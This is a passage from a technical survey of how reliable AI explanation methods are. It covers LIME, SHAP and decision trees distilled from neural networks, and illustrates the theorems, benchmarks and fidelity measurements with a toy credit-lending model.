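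The problem comes from the part in brackets, which differs between features and between applicants. It is negative for people in the lowest bin, so they see a negative coefficient for income even if a higher income always helps. In one test, the model was 10·x1 − 10·x2, with eight other features that had no effect on its output. The two slopes are equally steep, but the coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. When the researchers reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature's coefficient became zero, while the first feature's did not.

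A coefficient is zero whenever the two averages are equal. Suppose equal numbers of past applicants earned 20,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000, and all copies count equally. Someone who earns 50,000 would get an income coefficient of zero, however steeply the score rises with income, because the other three incomes also average 50,000. The surrogate's prediction for the case is also generally wrong, and adding more copies does not remove the error.

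These calculations assume a straight-line model and measure distance slightly differently from LIME's standard software. The proof could extend to models with limited curvature if the width is not too large. Garreau and von Luxburg later analysed the standard software and found the same good behaviour for straight-line models. They also found distortions that could mislead readers about models that divide cases into blocks, such as decision trees and random forests. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME gives meaningful explanations of straight-line models and simple decision trees. The strongest guarantees for LIME therefore cover models that an official could often understand without it.

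### Using an attribution to predict a change

An applicant who reads that income contributed +1 to a score will probably conclude that more income would raise it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat this inference as a statistical test. The applicant must use the attribution alone to choose between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income near the case and that it falls. Specificity is the lowest probability that the applicant chooses the first hypothesis, across all models in the family for which it is true. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the applicant chooses the second, across all models in the family for which that one is true. Choosing by coin toss gives 50% for both.

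The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A complete method gives numbers that sum to the prediction minus the average prediction. A linear method, applied to a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, bases each feature's number on that feature's effect alone. SHAP has both properties. For any such method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so the two can never total more than 100%, and the applicant is guaranteed no more than a coin toss would give.

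The reason is that a model can combine any behaviour near the case with any attribution. Consider two lenders that use only income, and whose scores run in straight lines between these points:

| Income (tens of thousands) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A's score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Lender B's score | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the comparison group is two people, one earning 20,000 and the other 80,000. Both lenders give them an average score of 0, so an applicant who earns 40,000 gets a SHAP value of +1 from either lender. Another 10,000 of income would raise the applicant's score with lender A but lower it with lender B. A SHAP value of zero can also mislead, because it does not mean that the model ignores the feature.

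The proof requires a comparison group that includes people outside the neighbourhood, and a family of models flexible enough to change slope where the proof needs it. Moderately sized ReLU networks are flexible enough, but straight-line formulas are not. The theorem does not cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not sum to the prediction minus the average.

Because a bank's model may not be the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over some very simple curves, of the form a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random. Under mild conditions on the comparison group, the sign of the attribution disagrees with that of the true slope at x = 1 between 25% and 50% of the time. In their experiments on networks trained on real data, SHAP was also close to guessing. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even on extremely simple functions with a single group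 of correlated features, and proposes giving one number to the whole group.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can answer one narrow question, whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. How small the change must be depends on how quickly the slope changes, which the gradient does not show, so a curvature limit is still needed. For larger changes, they recommend querying the model repeatedly. Someone at (4, 3) who wants to know whether a debt of 26,000 would be low enough for approval can ask the bank to run the application with that figure. The toy lender returns 0.2, an approval.

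### Grounds for overturning a decision

An applicant who accepts a refusal needs to know what to change. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask instead what evidence would help an applicant who believes the refusal was a mistake, and distinguish four kinds of error:

- **Normative:** the bank refused someone who would in fact have repaid.
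- **Epistemic:** given the applicant's true features, the real probability of repayment is on the other side of the bank's threshold.
- **Somewhere contestable:** the model makes an epistemic error about some case near the applicant's.
- **Somewhere inaccurate:** the model's probability is wrong for some case near the applicant's.

Only normative and epistemic errors are reasons to reverse this particular decision. Most models are slightly wrong somewhere near almost everyone.

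LIME can at best establish that the model is somewhere inaccurate. Suppose the applicant is right that, other things being equal, more income never lowers the real probability of repayment, but LIME gives income a negative weight w. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model must then be wrong about some nearby case if LIME's copies all lie nearby, their features vary independently, and

LIME's mean squared error < variance of (w · income) among the copies

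If the model were right about every nearby case, its probability would never fall as income rises, but the line LIME has fitted does fall. The non-falling function closest to a falling line is a constant, and the mean squared error of the best constant is the variance on the right-hand side. So if LIME's error is smaller than that variance, the model must be wrong about at least one nearby case.

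To use this result, the applicant needs LIME's error as well as its weights. If w is −0.5 per 10,000 and incomes among the copies have a standard deviation of 2,000, then w times income has a variance of 0.01, so LIME's typical error must be below 10 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that LIME uses raw amounts. If LIME groups incomes into bins, the coefficient can be negative even when more income always helps, so a negative sign on a standard chart may suggest a conflict that does not exist.

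Even a genuine conflict may not help the applicant. In a counterexample by Freiesleben and colleagues, the real probability of repayment is equal to a single feature x, and the bank approves anyone above 50%. The model's estimate is 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x beyond it:

| x | Real probability | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 55% | 90% | approve | approve |
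| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | approve | approve |
| 0.65 | 65% | 70% | approve | approve |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | approve | refuse |

For the applicant at 0.60, LIME fits the model perfectly and gives x a weight of −2, which contradicts the correct belief that a higher x makes repayment more likely. The model's estimates are wrong, but its decision is right for everyone within 0.1 of this applicant. LIME also gives x a weight of −2 for the applicant at 0.80, where the decision is wrong, so the weight does not show which of the two applicants the model judged correctly.

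Reversals and anchors can also reveal a wrong decision nearby. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on German credit records. The tree refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. If both applications deserve the same answer, one of the two decisions is wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

They therefore propose three other kinds of evidence. One is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models disagree about the applicant. The bank repeats its training procedure with different arbitrary choices, such as random starting weights, and counts the refusals and approvals. If 70 of 100 models refuse and 30 approve, at least 30% of them are wrong, whichever answer is correct. The 30% is a lower limit on how often the bank's procedure produces a model that misjudges this applicant. It is not the probability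 that this refusal is wrong, although it makes the refusal look less secure.

An applicant can also show that the bank used incorrect information. If the debt of 30,000 at (4, 3) was really 20,000, the toy lender's formula gives a score of 2, which does not justify a refusal. To find this out, the applicant must see the recorded features and be able to run the model with corrected ones. The applicant is assuming that the model is sound, which a bank that relies on it can hardly deny.

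Finally, the applicant can present relevant facts that the model does not use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that ideal models with more information make no more wrong decisions on average. The proof holds for an approval threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves a group with a 92% chance, so 8% of its decisions are wrong. New information divides the group into equal halves with chances of 100% and 84%. The lender now refuses the second half, although 84% of them would have repaid, so 42% of its decisions are wrong. The lender may still be right to consider the new facts, since it evidently cares more about defaults than about wrong refusals, but the number of wrong decisions does not reflect that preference.

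### Checking explanations from outside

A supervisor without access to a bank's model might want to check whether the bank's explanations are true. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who receives a set of cases, each with the model's decision and a local explanation. The auditor tries to estimate how often the explanations fail to match the model within the regions they describe.

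If an explanation of the refusal at (4, 3) covers debts between 25,000 and 35,000 and incomes between 35,000 and 45,000, the auditor needs decisions about other people in that range to check it. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that auditing works when the regions are reasonably large, and that the auditor cannot validate the explanations when too few cases fall within them. With many features, the regions are often far too small. Suppose each explanation covers one of four equally common bins for each of ten independent features. Only about one applicant in a million would share all ten bins with a given person, so a file of 100,000 decisions would usually contain nobody to compare. A match would be more likely if the features were correlated, but much less likely if the model had forty features.

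The difficulty of the audit depends on the auditor's access to the model. An auditor who can query the model can invent as many applicants in the region as necessary, but a supervisor who receives only printed decisions and explanations cannot. Passing the audit would be only a first step, because an explanation that matches the model locally can still mislead in other ways, and whoever supplies explanations can make them misleading on purpose.

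### When a small tree must exist

A global surrogate avoids the problem of tiny regions by covering all cases. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask when a small tree can approximate a model accurately. Each tree uses simple yes-or-no questions from a fixed family H, such as thresholds on single features. Its size is measured by its depth, the largest number of questions on any path. Its error is the share of cases on which it disagrees with the model, so lower error means higher fidelity.

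A model is approximable by H if, for every possible population of cases and every error above zero, some finite tree achieves that error. It is interpretable by H if the required depth also has a limit that depends on the error but not on the population:

depth needed for error ε ≤ r(ε)

Ordinary interpretability requires this only when ε is below some threshold, which may depend on the population. Uniform interpretability requires it for every ε.

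Bressan and colleagues prove that only three cases exist, rather than a range in which the depth grows slowly for some models and quickly for others, provided H is not too rich (technically, it has finite VC dimension, which holds for thresholds on a fixed set of features and for straight-line questions). The model is not approximable, it is approximable but not interpretable, or one constant depth suffices for every population and every error. In the third case, the tree may have to change with the population and the error, but its depth never has to exceed the constant.

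The proof turns a weak guarantee into a strong one. Suppose that for every population, some tree of depth d agrees with the model on at least 60% of cases:

1. Imagine a game in which one player picks a case and the other picks a tree of depth d. A classic theorem of game theory, the minimax theorem, implies that there is a lottery over trees that gives the right answer at least 60% of the time on each individual case.
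2. If enough trees from this lottery vote, the majority is right on every case. Because H is not too rich, a fixed number of trees, r, is enough however many cases there are.
3. Replace every leaf of the first tree with a copy of the second, every leaf of the result with a copy of the third, and so on. Label the final leaves by majority vote. The result is a single tree with a depth of at most r·d.

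This construction works for any finite set of cases, and a large enough sample approximates the whole population as closely as desired. If no depth d offers even the weak guarantee, then for each depth there is a population on which every tree that shallow fails. Bressan and colleagues mix these populations in the right proportions to build one on which any proposed limit r(ε) fails.

The toy lender illustrates the difference between the last two cases. A tree that asks straight-line questions can reproduce the lender's decisions exactly with three of them. A tree that uses thresholds on single features can match the decisions closely for any population if it takes enough steps along the line "income equals debt", but the number of steps needed grows without limit as applicants crowd closer to both sides of the line.

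This problem disappears if there is a margin, a gap around the boundary in which no applicants fall. If nobody's income is within 1,000 of their debt, the twenty or so steps from the earlier example are enough. Bressan and colleagues give the example of a model that approves everyone inside a circle. With a margin outside the circle, a polygon drawn in the gap perfectly separates approved applicants from rejected ones. By elementary geometry, eight straight cuts are enough if the gap is a tenth of the circle's radius, and 23 if it is a hundredth.

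For a bank's network, the word "constant" promises less than it seems to. Exact conversion already turns any ReLU network into a finite tree of straight-line questions, so every such network is interpretable in this sense, including those whose trees nobody could read. The constants can also be very large. A related theorem by Bressan and colleagues, which holds even for rich families of questions, limits the depth to

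d/(2γ²) · log(1/(2ε))

where γ is how far the weak guarantee exceeds 50%. If trees of depth 3 are right 60% of the time, this allows several hundred questions on a path for a fidelity of 95%. A much smaller tree might exist, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

Bressan and colleagues also do not address how much data or computing time finding a suitable tree would take. A supervisor who knows a good tree exists still cannot tell whether the bank's program found it, and has to measure the fidelity of the tree the bank submitted.

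## Local surrogates tested against known answers

A theorem can prove that an explanation method misleads people about some model, but it can't show how well the method works on the models people build. To find out more, researchers run the method on a model they already understand. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a survey of ways to evaluate explanations, calls this a white-box model check. The model can be a straight-line formula, a decision tree or a small network with weights set by hand. If the model uses only some of its features, researchers can count how many of those features the explanation identifies and how many irrelevant ones it adds.

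### Models built for the test

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) offers a collection of small networks, each with one behaviour that is hard to explain. In one network, some features cancel the effect of others, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring. Another network adds the same amount to the score of every possible answer when certain features rise. Those features cannot affect the outcome, so an explanation should give them a zero. Lee and colleagues set the weights by hand because a network trained on data from a known formula may learn a different one, and an explanation that disagreed with the known formula might then still be correct about the network.

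Results depend heavily on the model. *WOMBAT* (2026) uses models of molecules whose workings are known. It scores each method by average precision, which is 1 if the explanation ranks everything that matters above everything that doesn't. SHAP, estimated by sampling, scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on seven models. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer scored no better than the baseline, which ranged from 0.29 to 0.68. *Regional Explanations* (2026) reports that LIME has trouble finding the locally important features of a known model made of separate pieces, like the toy lender.

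A failure of this kind shows that a method can go wrong on a certain type of model. A supervisor can't use it to estimate how often a bank's explanations are wrong, because the test models aren't a sample of the models that banks use.

### Comparing explanations with exact formulas

RENTT, the conversion program by Monke and colleagues, makes it possible to use trained networks as well. Each leaf of the converted tree holds the network's exact formula for the cases that reach it, which gives two numbers per feature:

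effect = the feature's weight in the leaf's formula

contribution = that weight · the applicant's value

For the applicant at (4, 3), the formula is x1 − 3·x2 + 4. Income has an effect of 1 and contributes 4, while debt has an effect of −3 and contributes −9. These contributions and the constant of 4 add up to the score of −1.

Monke and colleagues trained networks on two simple functions and six public datasets, using two hidden layers of 8 and 4 units and inputs scaled to between 0 and 1. They compared the exact contributions with those from LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, a relative of SHAP that reveals the features in one order instead of averaging over all orders. The table gives the typical difference between two methods as a percentage of the average size of their values.

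| Data | Features | LIME and exact | SHAP and exact | BreakDown and exact | SHAP and BreakDown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 1 | 153% | 199% | 199% | almost 0 |
| 4·x1 + x2 + 0.001·x3 | 3 | 293% | 383% | 383% | 0.04% |
| Diabetes progression | 10 | 332% | 478% | 474% | 37% |
| California house prices | 8 | 384% | 549% | 384% | 328% |
| Iris species | 4 | 2,921% | 2,548% | 1,800% | 124% |
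| Diabetes diagnosis | 8 | 1,696% | 2,391% | 2,323% | 44% |
| Wine quality | 13 | 4,532% | 3,926% | 2,696% | 351% |
| Car ratings | 6 | 8,259% | 10,379% | 8,099% | 193% |

A ninth dataset, on types of forest, needed a larger network, and the three standard methods ran out of memory on it.

Monke and colleagues conclude that the standard methods fail to reproduce the true importances and that the gap grows with the complexity of the data. However, much of the gap comes from a difference in baseline rather than from error. SHAP and BreakDown measure contributions from the average case, while RENTT measures them from zero. On the straight-line function, the network reproduces the formula almost perfectly and the SHAP and BreakDown results are within 0.04% of each other, but the difference in baseline puts both 383% away from the exact contributions.

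To see how this happens, suppose the toy lender used x1 − 3·x2 + 4 for everybody. SHAP then gives −1 to income and −3 to debt, as calculated earlier, because it starts from 3, the average score among the four applicants behind trees A and B. RENTT starts from the constant, 4, and gives 4 to income and −9 to debt. Each set adds up to −1 when its starting value is included, and both are correct, but by the calculation behind the table they would be about 276% apart.

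Monke and colleagues concede that "importance" has several meanings and that a comparison like theirs may favour whichever meaning its authors prefer. They deliberately kept the different starting points in the comparison because they consider them part of each explanation. But RENTT's own contributions also depend on a choice. Each contribution is a weight multiplied by the feature's value, so a feature with a value of zero never contributes anything. Lee and colleagues include a test for this situation, giving a heart rate of zero as an example, and they expect a good method to return a nonzero number. RENTT's contributions would fail this test. Its effects avoid the problem, and they are also what an applicant needs to work out how much debt to repay.

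The jump from hundreds to thousands of percent in the lower half of the table has other causes. The last four tasks are classifications, for which RENTT leaves out the final step that turns scores into probabilities, so its contributions are in raw scores, which can be any size. The SHAP values for the car data average only about 0.06, which suggests that they are in probabilities. Monke and colleagues describe dividing the difference between two methods by the average size of both methods' values, but their published figures fit division by the first method's average alone. For SHAP on the car data, that means dividing 5.93 by 0.057, whereas dividing by the average for both methods would give a few hundred percent. The networks in the table were all the same size, so the trend is not evidence about larger ones.

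The last column is stronger evidence. SHAP and BreakDown use the same starting point and unit, and they agree whenever a model adds up a separate effect for each feature. On the house prices they differ by 328%, so the order in which BreakDown reveals the features must matter a lot. Two people with identical records could therefore get very different charts from two banks that used the same network.

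Monke and colleagues also ran each method on a network and on the tree converted from it, which avoids the dispute over meanings. LIME's two explanations differed by 2% to 38% when the task was to predict a number and by 14% to 277% when it was to predict a category. SHAP did about as badly. Monke and colleagues infer that the methods depend on how a model is written down. This inference is puzzling because LIME and SHAP use only a model's outputs, so they treat two models that give the same answer to every query as the same model. Random sampling explains some of the difference. The rest may come from the trees, which may lack branches for some of the invented cases used in the queries.

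A bank with a ReLU network of moderate size could use the exact effects to check the explanations it sends to applicants. This would measure how often explanations of a deployed model are wrong, which tests on the iris and wine datasets can't do.

### Explaining the same case twice

LIME generates its copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant give somewhat different numbers. According to Patel's *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued in 2018 that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and found that common methods did poorly on their measures.

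Patel trained a random forest on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, then used LIME and SHAP to explain the predictions for 120 people several times each. The median rank correlation between two runs was 0.944 for LIME and 0.997 for SHAP. The top three features were usually the same, so an official who asked for an explanation twice would normally see the same main reasons. The features' scores were less stable. As a share of the whole explanation, LIME's score for age varied about five times as much between runs as SHAP's.

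Patel then rounded everyone's age to the middle of one of three, five or ten bins before the forest received it. This changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the number of bins, the class stayed the same but SHAP's value for age shifted more than it did in 95% of comparisons between ordinary reruns. The largest typical shift was about 5% of the total explanation, and the top three features did not change. A reader might notice the shift by comparing the lengths of two bars, but not by reading only the main reasons.

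Patel proves that SHAP gives exactly the explanation it would give for the original forest if all the ages, including those in the comparison group, had been rounded first, so this is not a fault in SHAP's arithmetic. With LIME, rounding changed the explanation no more than an ordinary rerun did in four of the six versions, so a person with one chart from before and one from after could not have detected the rounding.

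*Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares ten LIME explanations for each of 100 images. Agreement on the ranking of the ten most influential patches averaged 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. Longer inputs seem to make LIME less stable. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) explains predictions about sequences of events and finds that LIME's stability falls as the sequences get longer, with a correlation of −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, an ensemble of trees. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) also finds that stability varies by model, with LIME most stable on random forests and least stable on LightGBM, another tree ensemble. A vendor's stability figure for LIME is therefore of little use to a bank unless it was measured on the bank's own model.

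A method can also easily give stable explanations that are wrong. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), SHAP gets a perfect stability score on two datasets because its numbers hardly varied between runs, and a program that printed the same chart for every applicant would get the same score.

### A closer fit that varies more

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared LIME with NDT-LIME, their version that replaces the straight line with a smoothed decision tree. The model being explained was a neural network with four hidden layers of 64 to 512 units. They measured fidelity by R² on the altered copies, and stability by the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations of the same case, where 1 means the numbers are in the same proportions. They also compared each case's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours, to see whether a small change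 in the input changes the explanation.

| Data | Fidelity, LIME → NDT-LIME | Stability, LIME → NDT-LIME | Similarity to neighbours, LIME → NDT-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 → 0.785 | 0.997 → 0.991 | 0.812 → 0.915 |
| Iris species | 0.554 → 0.860 | 0.994 → 0.943 | 0.743 → 0.820 |
| Wine | 0.321 → 0.518 | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.830 → 0.910 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.243 → 0.577 | 0.980 → 0.816 | 0.654 → 0.563 |
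| Forest cover | 0.362 → 0.632 | 0.984 → 0.931 | 0.890 → 0.849 |
| California house prices | 0.297 → 0.960 | 0.999 → 0.973 | 0.834 → 0.794 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 → 0.920 | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.956 → 0.978 |
| Ames house prices | 0.865 → 0.713 | 0.998 → 0.990 | 0.976 → 0.893 |

On the California data, ordinary LIME gave practically the same explanation every time, but the line it fitted accounted for only 30% of the variation in the network's outputs near the case. An official who reran it as a check would be reassured by the matching results without good reason. Its fidelity was below 0.6 on six of the eight datasets, and Patel found a similar median fidelity of 0.545 on the census records.

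NDT-LIME often had much higher fidelity than ordinary LIME, but it was less stable on all eight datasets. Similarity between neighbours rose on four datasets and fell on the other four. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos attribute the lower stability to the tree's greater flexibility, and suggest that more variation between runs may raise the chance of finding an insightful explanation. This could be true for a developer who runs the program ten times and compares the results, but an applicant normally receives only one explanation.

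Cosine similarity can also be high when two explanations rank the features differently. If one run gives three features coefficients of 10, 2 and 1 and the next gives them 10, 1 and 2, the cosine similarity is 0.99, but the rank correlation is only 0.5 because the second and third features have swapped places.

### When two methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem". They compared six explanation methods on four benchmarks and, as Sarpong and Commey report, found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two ways of computing SHAP, on tasks that included German credit records. The methods sometimes disagreed even on whether a feature counted for or against an outcome. *XALIGN* recommends investigating such disagreements before acting on a prediction, and treats agreement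 as a practical sign that an explanation is robust.

Sarpong and Commey object that a disagreement between methods is informative only if both are meant to calculate the same thing. They suggest first checking that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then comparing their baselines and how they treat absent features, and then measuring each method's sampling error against a longer run. They count a disagreement as real only if it remains after these steps.

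Agreement between methods seems to need the same caution. In the earlier toy lender examples, LIME with bins and SHAP both showed income counting against the applicant at (4, 3) and mattering more than debt. Yet more income would raise this applicant's score, and debt has three times the weight of income. Both methods compare the applicant with other people, so their agreement does not show what the applicant should change.

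### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis linked parts of its brain to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some matched by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks. Researchers run the usual analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and check whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

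Explanation methods often produce plausible results for models with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 that this can happen with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites similar findings for probes (small classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's activations), sparse autoencoders, and methods that search a network for a circuit or a simple algorithm. Its own experiments cover probes and principal components, not LIME or SHAP. In one experiment, probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones much better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

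The proposed remedy is a statistical test. The analyst scores the explanation of the real network, repeats the whole procedure on B random networks, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks match the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none match, 20 random networks are enough to bring p below the usual threshold of 0.05.

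*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests scoring feature attributions by their correlation with the effects of actually changing the features. A network with random weights still responds to income and debt, and a perfectly faithful method would describe those responses correctly. It would score perfectly on the real network and on every random one, so the p-value would be 1. The test is therefore suited to claims about what a network has learned. A bank that wants to know whether its explanations match its model still needs to compare them with the model's actual behaviour.

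### Attributions for language models

For a language model, the features are words or parts of words (tokens), and a known answer is harder to get. Lee and colleagues create one by planting a trigger, a piece of text that changes what the model does, and checking how much of the attribution falls on the trigger.

Other tests are weaker. *DMDIntel* (2026) shows SHAP's results for two sentences on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. For a hateful sentence, SHAP ranked two slurs first on both models, but it also tended to pick out words that suited the context but were not on the reference list. The model may not have relied on the words that matter to a human reader, so a method could match such a list and still be wrong about the model. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares several attribution methods on six models, but with only seven prompts.

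*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) reports that its own method scored 0.84 to 0.88 (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) on GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1. Newer models have since replaced all three. The most factually accurate model also had the highest score, and the paper proposes attribution quality as a proxy for a model's reliability, but three models are too few to establish that.

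Even a good score may be an artefact of the test. A common way to check an attribution is to keep the tokens it ranks highly, remove others, and see whether the model's output stays much the same. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can score better simply because more of the text is left in, so it controls how much information remains before comparing methods.

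## How closely distilled trees match their networks

Researchers can measure a distilled tree's fidelity by comparing its answers with the network's, without planting a trigger or setting weights by hand. Two measurements from June 2026 were 78% and 98%, and the trees that scored 98% have about 1,800 questions each.

### Size and agreement in control systems

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to operate a simulated electricity grid with 14 substations and 20 power lines. The network can choose among 219 switching actions to relieve an overloaded line. The researchers collected situations in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit, and fitted a decision tree to actions sampled from the network. The tree reached its cap of 100 leaves and had a depth of 18. It picked the network's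 top-ranked action in 78.3% of test situations and one of the network's top three in 99.9%.

Most of the 78.3% agreement probably comes from a single leaf, which always recommends the same action at substation 8 and holds 89.6% of the cases. If it takes a similar share of the test cases, the other 99 leaves can contribute at most 10.4 points of agreement, and a one-line rule that always recommended this action would match the network at least 67.9% of the time. The tree also has only 100 leaves, so it can recommend at most 100 of the 149 actions in the sampled data.

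More nodes did not help here. A forest of 100 trees, with almost a thousand times as many nodes, matched the network's first choice in only 63.3% of situations. Dmitruka and Freivalds suspect this is because they recorded three randomly sampled actions per situation, so the same situation could appear with contradictory answers.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, matched their networks much more closely with much larger trees. The networks steer simulated drones that exchange short messages while searching a 20-by-20 grid for three targets. For a team of five drones, trees with a depth of 15 and about 1,800 questions per drone matched the networks on 97.9% of decisions. Trees with a depth of 10 matched them on 91.2%. Increasing the depth to 20 more than doubled the number of questions, to about 4,200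 per drone, but improved the match by only 0.4 percentage points.

The choice of features affected fidelity more than depth did. Trees of depth 15 that used only the drones' raw observations reached 78.2% fidelity. Adding hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the messages received from neighbours, raised this by 20 points.

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees of up to 1,024 leaves to networks for ten standard control tasks. They measured the reward each tree earned, not how often it agreed with its network. The table gives six of the results, and rewards are comparable only within a row.

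| Task | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole) | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car uphill) | −102 | −101 |
| Swimmer (move a jointed swimmer) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 233 | 149 |
| Walker2d (walk on two legs) | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| HalfCheetah (run with a two-legged robot) | 5,023 | 8,898 |

The trees earned nearly as much reward as the networks on the simple tasks but only about half as much on walking and running, which Ringer and Tokic attribute to the limit on the number of leaves. Equal rewards would not prove that a tree behaves like its network, as the constructed example behind VIPER showed. On LunarLander the tree did better than the network, so the two must have acted differently. They must also have acted differently on the power grid, where the tree kept the system running for the full three weeks in 59 of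 100 trials and the network in 37.

### The cases an average can hide

Suppose a bank's network refuses 50 of 1,000 applicants. A tree that approves everybody would have a fidelity of 95% and could not explain a single refusal. A better tree might look like this:

| | Tree approves | Tree refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Network approves | 950 | 0 |
| Network refuses | 20 | 30 |

The tree agrees with the bank's network on 98% of decisions overall, but on only 60% of refusals, which are the only decisions the official reviews. A single overall figure doesn't show this gap, so an overseer should ask for the tree's fidelity on refusals and approvals separately.

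Distilled trees are especially likely to miss rare decisions, because programs grow trees by choosing questions that reduce the total error, and analysts often require a minimum number of cases in each leaf to keep the tree small. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), which compares 12 ways to summarise a random forest, sets this minimum at 10% of the training cases for most of its trees. With the same minimum, every leaf in a tree for the bank above would hold at least 100 applicants, of whom at most 50 were refused. No leaf could have a majority of refusals, so a tree that reports the majority decision would never clearly predict a refusal.

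Farooq and Iqbal found that 68% of the disagreements between their trees and networks occurred in crowded areas, where a drone had at least three neighbours within communication range, and only 7% occurred within two cells of another drone. They offer this as the reason the trees and networks have similar collision rates. However, the 7% is reassuring only if drones make more than 7% of their decisions at such close range. If they make 2% of their decisions there, for example, the trees disagree with the networks more than three times as often near a possible collision as they do on average.

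An official reviewing a single case can compare the tree's decision with the network's, which is already on file. If the tree approves an applicant whom the network refused, the official knows not to use the tree's reasons. This check does not help a supervisor predict decisions the network has not yet made, and it misses cases where the tree gives the network's answer for a different reason.

### The same answer for different reasons

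Dmitruka and Freivalds found such a difference in power grid control. They shuffled the values of one feature at a time to measure how much each controller depended on it. The network depended mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree depended mainly on how the substations were connected. An engineer who read the tree to understand the network would misunderstand what the network responds to, though the researchers warn that this kind of test is less reliable when features are correlated.

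The comparison is easier with a random forest, because it consists of trees and anyone can list the features they use. Mairhöfer and colleagues measured how closely each summary matched the forest's predictions and, separately, its use of features. They tested the methods on 11 simulations with known answers and 67 real datasets, and no method was best at everything.

SLIM, which fits a small tree with a separate linear formula in each leaf, matched the forest's predictions most closely on 23 of the 28 real datasets where the task was to predict a number. Another method picks the forest's "most representative" tree, the one most similar to all the others. This method was best at reproducing which features the forest used, but often poor at reproducing its predictions. In one simulation where only 8 of 100 features affected the outcome, the representative tree used all 100, contained 671 decisions,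 and matched the forest's predictions worse than any other method did.

Mairhöfer and colleagues treat the 92 irrelevant features in this tree as a flaw, which makes sense for someone who wants to learn about the outcome. But the tree came directly from the forest, so at least part of the forest splits on those features, and a supervisor checking the forest would want to know that. A summary that left them out would describe the outcome better but be less accurate about the forest. These results are for forests, and researchers can't list the features behind each decision of a neural network as easily.

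### Whether fewer leaves make a tree readable

Researchers usually measure how readable a tree is by counting its leaves or questions, but this count doesn't show how many questions a single decision takes. A supervisor who wants to understand all of a drone's behaviour has to consider about 1,800 questions, while an investigator looking into one decision follows a path of at most 15. The power-grid tree has 100 leaves, but one leaf within the top three levels holds 89.6% of the cases, so most cases take very few questions, though a rare one can take 18.

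Measuring a tree's complexity by its number of questions also ignores what the questions and leaves contain. SLIM's trees have few questions, but Mairhöfer and colleagues point out that this count leaves out the coefficients in the leaf formulas. A related method often produced trees with no questions, which scored a complexity of zero even though each tree's single leaf held a linear formula.

Ringer and Tokic use leaf count to measure how readable a tree is, but doubt that it is enough, since a larger tree with understandable features may be easier to read than a smaller one without them. They call for studies with users. When they tried to shrink trees, size did not reliably predict performance either. On a version of the LunarLander task, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned a reward of 237. Cutting it to 121 leaves lowered the reward to 137, but cutting it to 32 leaves gave a reward of 206.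 Rewards varied a lot between landings, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Proofs about the tree and claims about the network

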